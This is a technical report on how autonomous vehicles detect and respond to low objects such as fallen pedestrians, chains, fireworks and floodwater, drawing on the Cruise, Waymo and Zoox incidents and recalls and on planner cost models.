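On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an unoccupied driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. She was lying on the road, and was therefore a low-profile obstacle, when the taxi hit her. Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise, analysed the taxi's data, and Cruise (2024) released a redacted version of the analysis with a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with regulators.

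Cruise's software had correctly labelled the woman as a pedestrian and tracked her for more than 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. Within a second of that impact, the tracking became intermittent. She landed face down in the taxi's lane, about 6.5 metres in front of it. The software detected that something was ahead, so the taxi began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her. It struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), 0.78 seconds after she landed, and its left front wheel then ran over her.

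The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the first contact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

Exponent traced the pull-over to an error about which part of the taxi had hit her. The collision software chose between stopping in place and pulling over partly based on whether an impact was at the front, side or rear, which it determined from tracking data recorded just before the impact. By then the taxi's body hid most of the woman from the relevant lidars, which could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the taxi, so the software recorded a side collision and chose to pull over.

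The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was meant to stop, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. The software therefore rejected the position and moved the taxi forward to find another.

A wide-angle camera on the taxi's left side captured the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not label or track them. The taxi stopped when it did because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software treated this as a vehicle fault. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

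Labels played a different role here than in Tempe. Cruise's collision software treated anything that was not a motor vehicle or other large object as a possible person, so Exponent concluded that the changing labels did not contribute to the pull-over, but the error in the car's estimate of her position did. Adding a perfect "person lying down" class to the detector would not have fixed that error unless it also improved the track.

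Koopman is more critical of the overall design, arguing that the software behaved as if it had forgotten a pedestrian it had tracked to within a few metres of the taxi, even though the pedestrian's collision with the Nissan was in view. Given that recent history, he thinks the taxi should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. Exponent's explanation of the side-impact error doesn't address this criticism, because an engineer could have added such a rule without improving the detector.

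It is less clear whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her at all. Cruise says that it "unavoidably" struck her, while Exponent says only that the collision may not have been avoidable. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have had to command braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid contact. She landed in the lane at that same moment, so a computer would have needed to react instantly.

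Koopman replies that the software had earlier warnings. The taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, and it did not slow down when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. Slowing down at either point would have given the taxi more time, and even late braking could have reduced the force of the collision. The taxi's second movement is harder to defend, because Exponent itself says an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

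Cruise recalled the collision software on all 950 of its driverless systems in November. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) says the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the vehicle's path. Cruise says the taxi would have stayed still with the updated software. The report doesn't explain how the new software decides when a taxi should stay still, so it is hard to judge how well the fix would work when a person falls in a different position.

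### A cat beneath a Waymo and a rider beside a Zoox

On 27 October 2025, a Waymo driverless taxi killed KitKat, a shop cat well known in San Francisco's Mission District. Accounts differ on when he went under the car.

Waymo said that its car had stopped to pick up passengers and that the cat darted beneath it as it was pulling away.

Witnesses told local reporters that the cat had been in front of the stopped car before he went underneath.

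Security-camera footage that became public in December appears to show the cat under the stationary car and a woman crouching beside it. The car then drives off.

If the cat ran beneath the car when it was already moving, the software had very little time to respond, but if he was there before the car set off, it could have waited. The video supports the second version. The woman crouching beside the car was also a clue that something was wrong, and the car's outward-facing sensors should have been able to detect her even if they couldn't detect the cat. None of the three accounts includes the car's internal record, so we can't tell from them whether the software never detected the cat or detected him and then deleted the track.

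Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, had a similar problem earlier that year. On 8 May 2025, one of its empty robotaxis braked for an electric scooter at an intersection in San Francisco. By Zoox's account, the rider ran into the robotaxi at low speed after it had stopped, and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started moving again and finished its turn before stopping, but did not touch the rider again.

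Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles later that month. It said the update improved the tracking of people very close to a robotaxi and would prevent the vehicle from moving when one of them might be in danger. The rider was not hit again, but the robotaxi had repeated an important part of the Cruise failure by driving off while a person lay next to it.

### Remembering what went under the car

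A tracker that simply counts misses makes no distinction between looking at a place and finding it empty, and being unable to look. The difference is easy to express as a probability. If P is the probability that an object is present and d is the chance that the sensors would detect it if it were, then after a frame with no detection

new P = P × (1 − d) / (1 − P × d)

Suppose the tracker starts with a 95% probability that an object is present. If the object should be in plain view, with a 90% chance of being detected in each frame, three empty frames reduce that probability to about 2%, and the tracker can reasonably delete the track. If the object would be under the car, where no sensor can detect it, empty frames provide no evidence that it has gone, so the probability stays at 95% for as long as the car waits.

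To use this rule, the software needs a map of the car's blind zones. Engineers can calculate one from the sensor positions and the shape of the car's body, but nearby vehicles and people create more blind zones, which the software has to calculate as the car drives. The software also has to store each object's position relative to the road. As the car rolls forward, it can then track the timber's position under the bumper and towards the front wheels, and the planner can stop the car before the wheels reach it.

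The software should be more cautious with animals and people, because they may move while hidden. A cat that went under the front bumper five seconds ago could be behind any of the wheels, so the software should treat the whole space under the car as possibly occupied until a sensor detects the cat coming out or confirms that the space is empty. A label change should not erase the memory of the object. The software needs new evidence to relabel the cat as a paper bag, and the cat's disappearance under the car doesn't count.

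Memory works only if the software detected the object in the first place. It can't help with a cat that crept under the car while the car was switched off, or with a chain that the detector never reported. Memory can also be wrong. If a detected cat slips out unnoticed, or a false detection seems to go under the bumper, the software will keep avoiding an empty space until something clears the record.

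### Sensors beneath the car

A sensor under the car can confirm that the space is empty, which memory alone cannot do. But the low clearance limits how much a camera there can see. A camera mounted 15 cm above the road and pointing straight down, with a 120° field of view, covers a circle only about half a metre across. An underside measuring 4.7 by 1.9 metres has more than 40 times the area of that circle.

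Cameras that look sideways under the car can cover more ground from fewer positions, but the wheels block part of the view, and a person pressed against one camera could block its view completely. Mud and road salt would soon cover the lenses, and at night the cameras would need their own lights. Short-range radar and ultrasonic sensors don't need light, but both would have to distinguish a small animal's echoes from those of the road and the car's own metal.

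Checking the space only before the car moves is easier than identifying debris at speed. The system can compare several images taken while the car is stationary and look for anything that wasn't there when the car parked. It doesn't have to identify the object as a cat, a child's hand or a shopping bag, because the car should stay where it is whenever the space isn't empty.

### Waiting until the space is clear

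The strictest remedy is to forbid the car from moving until its software has positive evidence that the path is clear, including the ground under the car. Koopman draws this lesson from the San Francisco crash, arguing that the position of every vulnerable road user, potentially including anyone under the car, should be unambiguous before the car tries to move.

The area to check is larger than the lane ahead. When a car pulls away, its rear wheels roll over ground that was between the axles, so something can be well behind the front bumper and still be in danger. If the front wheels are turned, the rear wheels also cut towards the inside of the bend. The software would have to calculate the whole area that the wheels and underbody will cross, then allow the car to move only if each part of it passes one of two tests:

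- A working sensor has just observed it to be empty.
- A sensor observed it to be empty earlier, and the software has monitored every way in since then.

Detecting nothing wouldn't be enough to show that an area is clear. If a sensor is dirty or something blocks its view, the area it should cover becomes unknown, and the car has to wait or get help.

After a collision, the rule should be even stricter, because the impact may have damaged a sensor or pushed a person where no sensor can detect them. Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for a remote assistant. In San Francisco, Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already dragging the woman. If the taxi had stayed still for even ten seconds, they could have checked the side camera, where her legs were visible. Minutes later, emergency crews asked the remote staff over the taxi's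 communication link to keep it still while they freed her.

A car left standing in traffic can block an ambulance, and another driver may run into it. Koopman suggests that public criticism of earlier robotaxi breakdowns that blocked streets may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly. But moving a car a few metres reduces the risk of a second collision only if nobody is underneath it. If the software can't rule out that someone is there, it would be safer to leave the car where it is with its hazard lights on.

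For ordinary departures, the delay depends on how often the software raises false alarms and how quickly someone can clear them. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 departures a day and its software wrongly reports something under the car once in every thousand. Each day, 100 cars would wait unnecessarily. If a remote assistant can check a live underbody image and release each car in 20 seconds, passengers may hardly notice. If the cars have no underbody cameras, the assistant can't see the space either, and someone at the scene may have to look underneath.

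## How the car chooses between driving on, slowing, braking and steering

When the planner has to act on a low object, it may have only a position, a rough height, a doubtful label and half a second of tracking. It can't wait for certainty, because the car has less room to stop as it gets closer. It has to pick the action with the least bad outcome on average across everything the object might be.

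### Weighing the options

Many planners generate a set of candidate paths and speeds, give each one a cost and follow the cheapest. If the software isn't sure what an object is, the cost of an action is an average over the possibilities:

expected cost of an action = Σ P(kind of object) × cost of the action for that kind

Suppose an object is either harmless or dangerous, and let p be the probability that it is dangerous. The penalties below are illustrative and don't come from any company.

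- Driving on costs 100p. It costs nothing if the object is harmless and 100 if it is dangerous.
- Slowing costs 2 + 30p. The 2 covers the delay and the small risk from traffic behind. A car that has lost a little under half its speed has about 30% of its original kinetic energy, so hitting a dangerous object costs 30 instead of 100.
- Hard braking costs 8 whatever the object is, as long as the car stops in time. The 8 covers the jolt to passengers and the chance that the vehicle behind runs into the car.

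| Probability that the object is dangerous | Driving on | Slowing | Hard braking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.3 | 8 | Driving on |
| 0.10 | 10 | 5 | 8 | Slowing |
| 0.50 | 50 | 17 | 8 | Hard braking |

The car drives on when p is below about 0.03, slows when p is between 0.03 and 0.20, and brakes hard when p is above 0.20. Driving on and slowing have equal costs at the first threshold (100p = 2 + 30p), and slowing and hard braking have equal costs at the second (2 + 30p = 8). If p fluctuates around 0.20 from frame to frame, the car may alternate between slowing and hard braking.

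When p is 0.05, slowing is the right choice, even though the object will prove harmless in 19 cases out of 20. A passenger would call those 19 false alarms. A good decision rule causes some unnecessary slowing, because a car that never slowed for a carton would take too much risk with timber.

The thresholds depend on the traffic behind the car. With nobody behind, hard braking might carry a penalty of 3, and the car would brake at almost any p above 0.03. With a lorry close behind, the penalty might be 20, and the car would slow rather than brake hard until p reached 0.60.

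### When the cost of impact is too low

The planner can also choose badly when the car has perceived the object correctly. Suppose the penalty for hitting a dangerous object should be 100, but the software sets it lower and reduces the penalty for a slower impact by the same proportion.

| Impact cost in the software | Car slows above | Car brakes hard above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
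| 20 | 0.14 | Never |
| 10 | 0.29 | Never |
| 2 | Never | Never |

If the impact penalty is set to 20, the car drives on when the probability p that the object is dangerous is 0.10, even though the true expected penalty for driving on is 10 and the penalty for slowing is 5. If the impact penalty is set to 2, the car drives into the object even when p is 1. Better sensors wouldn't help, because p is already correct.

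A wrong label can have a similar effect by changing p. If the car labels a timber as a plastic bag, p is nearly zero, so a high penalty for hitting timber makes no difference.

A jointly trained system may have no explicit collision penalty for an engineer to check. The network learns how strongly to avoid objects from the driving in its training data, and good human drivers hit so few objects that recordings of them contain little direct evidence of how bad a collision is.

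### Slowing to get a better measurement

Slowing also lets the software decide later, with better data, a benefit the example leaves out. Suppose a car travelling at 60 km/h detects the 15 cm timber 70 metres ahead. If it holds its speed, it must start braking by the time it is 31 metres away, when the timber is 10 pixels high and two or three laser beams strike it. If it instead slows gently at 2 m/s², it reaches 40 km/h with 23 metres to go. At that speed it can wait to brake until it is 16 metres away, when the timber is 19 pixels high and about five beams strike it.

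A planner that compares only the immediate drawbacks of each action will undervalue slowing. Some planners account for this by evaluating several possible futures, including one in which the next few frames show that the object is a bag and the car speeds up again.

### Steering around the object

Suppose steering into the next lane carries a penalty of 4 if the lane is clear, plus 200q, where q is the probability that the car would hit something there. If q is zero, steering has a lower penalty than hard braking for every p, so the car in the example would never need to brake hard. If q reaches 0.02, such as from a one-in-fifty chance of hitting an undetected motorcycle, the penalty for steering rises to 8 and steering loses its advantage.

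Steering is most useful at high speed. Moving 2 metres sideways with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² takes about 1.4 seconds. Including the half-second delay assumed throughout, a car at 110 km/h needs 58 metres to steer around an object and 93 metres to stop. At 40 km/h it needs 21 metres to steer around the object but only 16 to stop, so in town a car with room to steer usually has room to stop. On a motorway, a car between about 58 and 93 metres from the object can avoid it by steering but not by braking, though a sharp swerve is also more likely to end in loss of control at that speed. Among human drivers, half of the debris deaths follow an avoidance manoeuvre, which is a reason to set the basic penalty for swerving well above zero.

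### Can the car pass over it?

The planner bases much of its p on the traversability judgement, which is partly geometric. The car can drive over an object only if the object is lower than the car's ground clearance and, when the tyres can't roll over it, fits between the wheels.

Both tests use imperfect measurements. Suppose a timber 10 cm high and one metre long lies across the middle of the lane, and the car has 15 cm of clearance and 1.35 metres between the inner edges of its tyres. If the measurements are exact, the car clears the timber by 5 cm above and 17.5 cm on each side. But if the height estimate has a standard deviation of 3 cm, there is about a 5% chance that the timber is too tall. If the combined error in the timber's position and the car's path has a standard deviation of 10 cm, there is an 8% chance that a tyre hits it. Together, these risks make p about 0.12, so the car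 should slow.

Closer to the timber, the errors might shrink to 1 cm and 5 cm. The chance of contact then falls to less than one in a thousand, so the car can straddle the timber. It should finish slowing before it gets there, because braking lowers the nose and reduces the clearance.

Other parts of the judgement have little to do with the object's dimensions.

**Solidity.** A car can push through an empty carton much taller than its ground clearance, but not through a concrete block of the same size. The software can't tell them apart by shape, so it has to rely on a label, on texture, or on movement, such as a bag lifting in the wind. Even when the software is sure a carton is cardboard, some caution is warranted, because the carton may contain something heavy or an animal.

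Chains, hoses, ropes, cables and netting may be only a centimetre or two high, so they pass any clearance test, but a wheel can still catch one and wind it around an axle. If a chain is strung between posts, software that measures the gap beneath it has to compare that gap with the height of the whole car, not with the ground clearance.

The software should never plan a path that passes over something that may be alive, even if the object is low enough to straddle, because an animal may lift its head or a person may move an arm.

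In principle, a very high penalty could replace that last rule. If hitting a person carries a penalty of 10,000 on the scale used above, the car should slow once the chance that the object is a person passes about one in 3,500, and brake hard above one in 500. But no classifier described so far produces probabilities reliable enough for those thresholds. Softmax can assign a probability of 99% to a wrong label. A rule that removes such paths from the list altogether doesn't require probabilities this accurate.

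The rule still needs a definition of "may be alive". If any nonzero probability counted, the car would stop for leaves. One workable definition counts anything large enough to be a child or an animal as alive until the software has positive evidence that it isn't. A hedgehog on a motorway with a lorry close behind is a harder case, because braking for it puts people at risk. A developer could reasonably keep the rule absolute for anything that might be a person and instead heavily penalise hitting small animals, provided the software can tell them apart.

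The tests can disagree, and the planner should follow the one that forbids passing:

| Object | Low enough to pass over? | What decides | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat strip of tyre | Yes | Clearance and wheel position | Straddle it |
| Slack chain | Yes | Entanglement | Steer around it or stop |
| Empty carton, 40 cm high | No | Solidity, and what may be inside | Slow, and steer around it if the next lane is clear |
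| Curled-up cat | Perhaps | Life | Steer around it or stop |

### The utility pole in Phoenix

Waymo's recall filings are some of the clearest public evidence of how this stage can fail. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns its cars and can usually fix the defect with a software update, so a recall of several thousand vehicles doesn't mean that several thousand vehicles crashed or went back to a garage. All the cars in the cases below were using Waymo's ADS.

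On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it drove into a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt, but the car suffered some damage. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, Waymo explains that a collision with a pole or similar permanent object could occur if four conditions were all true:

1. The object stood within the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
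2. The perception system gave the object a "low damage score".
3. The object was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

A utility pole is tall, unlike the obstacles in this report, and should be easy for the sensors to detect. The case is useful because the second condition documents a normally hidden step between perceiving an object and choosing a path. The software must have detected something in order to score it. Waymo doesn't define the score, but the name suggests an estimate of the harm that contact would do, which is the impact cost in the example above. If that estimate is low enough, the software chooses a path straight through the pole.

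The first and fourth conditions help explain how such an error could go unnoticed in testing. Most poles stand behind a kerb, so a map edge keeps the car away from them whatever their score. Others have a fence or a parked car beside them. A wrong score would make no visible difference until a car encountered a bare pole on open tarmac and had a reason to drive towards it.

Waymo updated the software to respond better to poles and added hard edges to its maps. The map change protects the car only from mapped poles, so the software change matters more for lost cargo, which is never on the map. Waymo doesn't explain the low score, and the entry for the cause of the defect contains only a code for "not reported", so it's unclear whether the software gave all poles a low score or misjudged this one.

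### Chains, gates and a federal investigation

Eight days before the pole crash, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24-016, into what it called unexpected behaviour by Waymo's fifth-generation ADS. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the opening summary of the case, lists 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes. None caused an injury. The incidents included collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, and possible traffic violations such as driving in opposing lanes.

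Ten days later the list had grown to 31 incidents and included the pole. In *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), NHTSA wrote that several crashes involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". It asked Waymo to explain the decision-making behind each incident, and to supply video alongside the planned path and the predicted movements of other road users. Those records could show whether the software failed to detect an obstacle or detected it and chose badly. If the software had detected a chain and judged it passable, the reconstruction would show the chain with the planned path running through it.

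A second letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), classes gates and chains that control traffic on private property as traffic control devices, along with signs and signals. On that view, a chain across a driveway is an instruction not to enter as well as an obstacle. Driving through it may therefore be wrong even if the chain is plastic, which a planner would miss if it considered only damage to the bumper.

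Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 vehicles in May 2025. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), describes seven collisions with chains or gates that NHTSA had identified between December 2022 and April 2024, and nine more that Waymo reported for February to December 2024. None of the 16 caused an injury.

Waymo attributes the 16 collisions to how its software detected the object or how it responded to the detection. It doesn't specify which applied to each collision, and gives no further cause. A thin chain might return too few laser points to be detected, while a solid gate is hard to miss, so the collisions may well have different explanations. Engineers would fix a missed chain with better sensing or training. If the software detected the chain but wrongly judged it passable, they would change the penalty the planner assigns to driving through it.

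Waymo says it was already working on the problem when NHTSA opened its investigation, and that a software release of 7 November 2024 "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but it gives no figures for the reduction. The whole fleet had the release by 26 December. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and Waymo doesn't say whether that car had received the update.

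NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025 without further action. *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that the agency cited the pole and barrier recalls and its own analysis of the data. By then the investigation had grown to cover 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which involved an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The closure doesn't establish how often the updated cars still misjudge a chain.

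### Fireworks in San Francisco

On 4 July 2026, two Waymos in San Francisco drove over lit fireworks. Passengers in one of them filmed it. According to WSOC-TV (2026), passenger Rose Peterson said that the car was pulling up to a four-way stop while a man set off a firework in the middle of the road, and that it then started driving. Infobae's *¿Estamos en llamas?* (2026) reports that a person in the street tried to wave the car to a stop. The car drove through the sparks, and Waymo said that it was undamaged.

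The other car, which was empty, drove over a small firework near the 1200 block of Connecticut Street and caught fire, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Nobody was hurt in either incident.

A firework is small and light enough to pass the tests of clearance, solidity and entanglement, and it isn't alive. Its danger is heat, which none of those tests covers. The software may also have classified the smoke and sparks as harmless, like exhaust steam, in which case the car would drive on.

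That is only one possible explanation. The software may not have detected the firework, or may have detected it too late. It is also unclear whether the software detected the person waving. According to CBS News' *Waymo looking into vehicles driving over fireworks in San Francisco*, Waymo said it was evaluating both incidents but named no technical cause. The passengers' video can't show which explanation is correct.

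Whatever the cause, the software could take a useful precaution without recognising fireworks. If people are standing back from an empty patch of road and one of them is waving at the car, that is good evidence that the patch is dangerous. The planner could raise p for anything in that patch, and waiting a few more seconds at a stop sign has almost no downside.

### Flooded lanes

In its 2026 flood recall, Waymo describes a car that detected the hazard but chose the wrong action. On 20 April, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. Its software detected water that might be "untraversable", but the car continued at reduced speed. The flood swept it into a creek, according to Ferrell (2026) in *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect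 as a Waymo on faster roads that "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane that might be untraversable. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles.

Slowing is a good compromise for timber because a slower impact does less damage. It reduces the danger of deep water much less, because deep water can float a car even at walking pace. In the example, suppose slowing cuts the penalty for the hazard only from 100 to 90, so that the expected penalty for slowing is 2 + 90p. Slowing then never has the lowest expected penalty, and the car should drive on when p is below 0.08 and stop when it is above. A planner that used the timber penalties for water would sometimes slow when it should either drive on or stop.

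Nothing in the filing shows that Waymo's planner works this way, and a flood is not an object lying on the road. But in both cases the sensors detect a surface, and the danger depends on something they can't measure directly, which for a flood is the depth of the water.

As its first remedy, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather controls and map changes. NHTSA (2026) accepted this as an interim measure and required an amended report describing the final remedy. Even with these restrictions, another Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta in May, and Waymo paused service there and in four Texas cities.

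Waymo resumed public service in San Antonio in September. By then it had updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust its route, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). In October it opened the service to all riders in the city, KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reports.

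Then, on 18 November, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco and several Waymos stopped in the street. One blocked a flooded intersection beside the Panhandle and another sat disabled on Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Waymo paused its Bay Area service that day. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the cars as seemingly "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. If the water disabled them, they should have stopped before entering it. If the software stopped them, it may have avoided the San Antonio error but blocked traffic by acting too late for the cars to stop somewhere safe.

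Five days later, Waymo suspended the service again, this time before the storms arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Keeping the cars off the road avoids the choice between driving on, slowing, braking and steering. This works for weather that forecasters can predict a day ahead, but not for unpredictable hazards such as a ladder falling off a van.

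### Closed freeway lanes

A planner often has to weigh one hazard against another. Waymo's construction-zone recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles, may involve an error in this weighing. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that its ADS wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

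The steering example shows how the priority error could work. Moving into the next lane has a penalty of 4 + 200q, and hard braking has a penalty of 8. A coned-off lane often looks empty, and if the planner sets q to zero, the penalty for steering is 4, so the car goes between the cones. But the cones are there because people and machines may be further along the lane. If that makes q 0.05, the penalty for steering is 14, and the car should brake in its own lane, even if the planner was right about the first hazard.

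Waymo doesn't identify the other hazards, so we can't tell whether any of them was debris. It is also unclear from the filing how many of the seven cars failed to recognise the zone. Six earlier events in Phoenix seem to have been this simpler failure, since those cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. One passenger's account of a drive in May fits either explanation. Elliot Slade told reporters that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that his Waymo "sped up", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

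An earlier recall is a better-documented case of misplaced priority. In 2025, some Waymos stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing, then drove on before the lights went off. Waymo explained in a filing published by NHTSA (2025) that the software could conclude that the waiting car was impeding the bus and should move. The feature that kept cars from impeding such vehicles had been there for some time, but it caused this behaviour only after Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Any list of priorities can have the same problem, because changing one estimate can alter which rule takes precedence in a situation that nobody was trying to change.

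Waymo's remedy was new software that gives construction zones higher priority over other hazards, recognises them better and slows the car when it might be in one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and all the affected vehicles had the new software by 29 June.

Waymo cars again entered closed freeway lanes, eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered a coned-off work area on 9 November. Two days later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway operation in its other markets too, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports.

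On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall of 4,488 vehicles over closed freeway lanes. It reported no related collisions or injuries and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The June update evidently didn't fix the whole problem. Without Waymo's internal records, outsiders can't tell whether the cars failed to recognise the closed lanes or recognised them but prioritised something else.

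## How uncertain detection becomes hesitation, sudden braking or swerving

Many times a second, the planner uses its latest estimate of what lies ahead to choose whether to drive on, slow down, brake or steer. A person who has started braking for a piece of timber usually keeps braking. If a planner decides afresh in every frame and its estimate keeps crossing the threshold between two actions, the car keeps switching between them.

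### Alternating decisions

Suppose the planner runs ten times a second, and p is again the probability that an object is dangerous. With the thresholds from the previous section, the car slows when p is above 0.03 and brakes hard when it is above 0.20. In six successive frames, p is 0.02, 0.05, 0.02, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.30. The car drives on, slows, drives on, brakes hard, slows and brakes hard again within about half a second.

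Each of those choices is the best one for the estimate at that moment, but they work badly together. Brakes need time to build up pressure, so a command that lasts a tenth of a second jolts the passengers but barely slows the car. If the car keeps alternating between slowing at 2 m/s² and braking at 6 m/s², it averages about 4 m/s². From 110 km/h, it then needs about 132 metres to stop instead of 93.

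Switching between steering and braking can be worse. In the earlier example, steering was better than hard braking only while the estimated chance of hitting something in the next lane was below 2%. Suppose that estimate rises from 1% to 3% after the car has accelerated sideways at 4 m/s² for 0.4 seconds. The car has shifted about 30 cm and is moving sideways at 1.6 m/s. It needs another 0.4 seconds to cancel that movement, and ends up about 65 cm off its original line. During those 0.8 seconds, at 110 km/h, it gets 24 metres closer to the timber.

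### Smoothing and separate thresholds

Developers can make the car respond more steadily by having it wait until several frames give the same result, by averaging the estimates, or by setting different thresholds for starting and ending a manoeuvre. The table applies each method to the same six frames.

| Frame | p | No smoothing | Three frames in a row | Running average | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
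| 1 | 0.02 | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on |
| 2 | 0.05 | Slow | Drive on | Drive on | Slow |
| 3 | 0.02 | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on | Slow |
| 4 | 0.25 | Brake | Drive on | Slow | Brake |
| 5 | 0.15 | Slow | Drive on | Slow | Brake |
| 6 | 0.30 | Brake | Slow | Slow | Brake |

If the car slows only after three consecutive frames that warrant at least slowing, it starts at frame 6 instead of frame 2. At 110 km/h, it travels about 12 metres during that 0.4-second delay. Hard braking also starts late, because three consecutive frames above 0.20 can't occur before frame 8. A car that needed its full 93 metres to stop and started braking 12 metres late would hit the timber at about 44 km/h. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe had a similar purpose, and a car at 110 km/h would travel 31 metres in that time.

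The running average in the table is

new average = 0.7 × old average + 0.3 × latest p

The average starts at 0.02 and reaches 0.17 by frame 6, so the car slows from frame 4 without alternating. If p stays at 0.30, the average passes 0.20 at frame 7, three frames after an unsmoothed planner would first have braked hard.

Both methods work best when errors vary from frame to frame. If 5% of frames wrongly call for slowing and the errors are independent, a given run of three frames has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being all wrong. But a shadow that looks like timber in one frame will probably look like timber in the next, so waiting may just delay the false alarm.

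Using separate thresholds to start and end each response avoids the delay. In the last column, the car starts slowing when p rises above 0.03 but returns to normal driving only when p falls below 0.01. It starts braking hard when p is above 0.20 and releases the brakes only when p is below 0.10. Thermostats work the same way to keep a boiler from switching on and off every few seconds.

The disadvantage is that false alarms last longer. If a shadow raises p to 0.25 and p takes a second to fall below 0.10, the car slows by about 22 km/h unnecessarily. If p settles at 0.02, the car in this example keeps slowing, so the planner also needs a time limit or a minimum speed.

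### Slowing early and keeping a safe option open

Gentle slowing allows better measurements and also reduces the harm from a wrong decision. A car that brakes at 1.5 m/s² for two seconds slows from 110 to 99 km/h, which cuts the distance it then needs to stop from 93 metres to 77. If the object turns out to be a shadow, the passengers may hardly notice the slowing.

However, the car can't ease off for every faint detection. At motorway speed, the combined detector from Ramos and colleagues would make it do so about once a minute.

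A contingency planner deals with uncertainty by preparing two continuations from the same opening movement. One assumes that the object is harmless, and the other that the car has to stop. The planner accepts an opening movement only if the car can still complete either continuation at the end of it. The time it can spend collecting more frames at a constant speed is

time to spare = (distance to object − stopping distance) / speed

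At 60 km/h, a car 60 metres from an object has 1.7 seconds to decide whether to brake. At 80 km/h it has 0.35 seconds, and at 110 km/h it has none, because it already needs more than 60 metres to stop. The time available is a better guide to how much smoothing the car has time for than a fixed rule of three frames, since a slow car can wait for a dozen frames and a fast one may have to act on the first.

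The method can't recover time lost to late detection. It also takes a lot of computation when several objects are in doubt. Five objects, each either harmless or dangerous, have 32 combinations, and the planner can't prepare a full set of movements for every combination in a tenth of a second without shortcuts. It must also check that stopping is safe, which it may not be if a lorry is close behind.

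### An independent detector that can brake

None of these methods helps if the main software never reports the object. Perception Simplex, the safety design by Bansal and colleagues, adds a second detector for such misses. The main software does the normal driving, which in the group's tests was Apollo 5.0, an open-source system from the Chinese company Baidu. Alongside it, the simple lidar method Depth Clustering produces its own list of obstacles, without naming them. Whenever either list changes, the safety layer goes through three steps:

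1. It checks whether the main software has reported something in the same place as each obstacle on its own list.
2. If an obstacle is missing from the main list, it calculates whether the car and the obstacle could meet before the car can stop.
3. If they could, it overrides the main software and applies the brakes.

The group tested the design by simulating a car with another vehicle in its path. The car started at one of eight speeds, from 18 to 144 km/h, and one of ten distances, from 10 to 100 metres. The researchers ran each combination ten times for each of three versions, or 2,400 runs in all:

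- the main software driving alone
- a car that braked from the first instant, as the best possible case
- the full design, with the obstacle deliberately deleted from the main software's output

The full design matched the best possible case up to the calculated safe speed of 64 km/h. Above that speed it collided more often, because the lidar method could no longer guarantee detection in time. It still stopped safely in some faster runs, and Bansal and colleagues say false alarms helped by making the car brake early.

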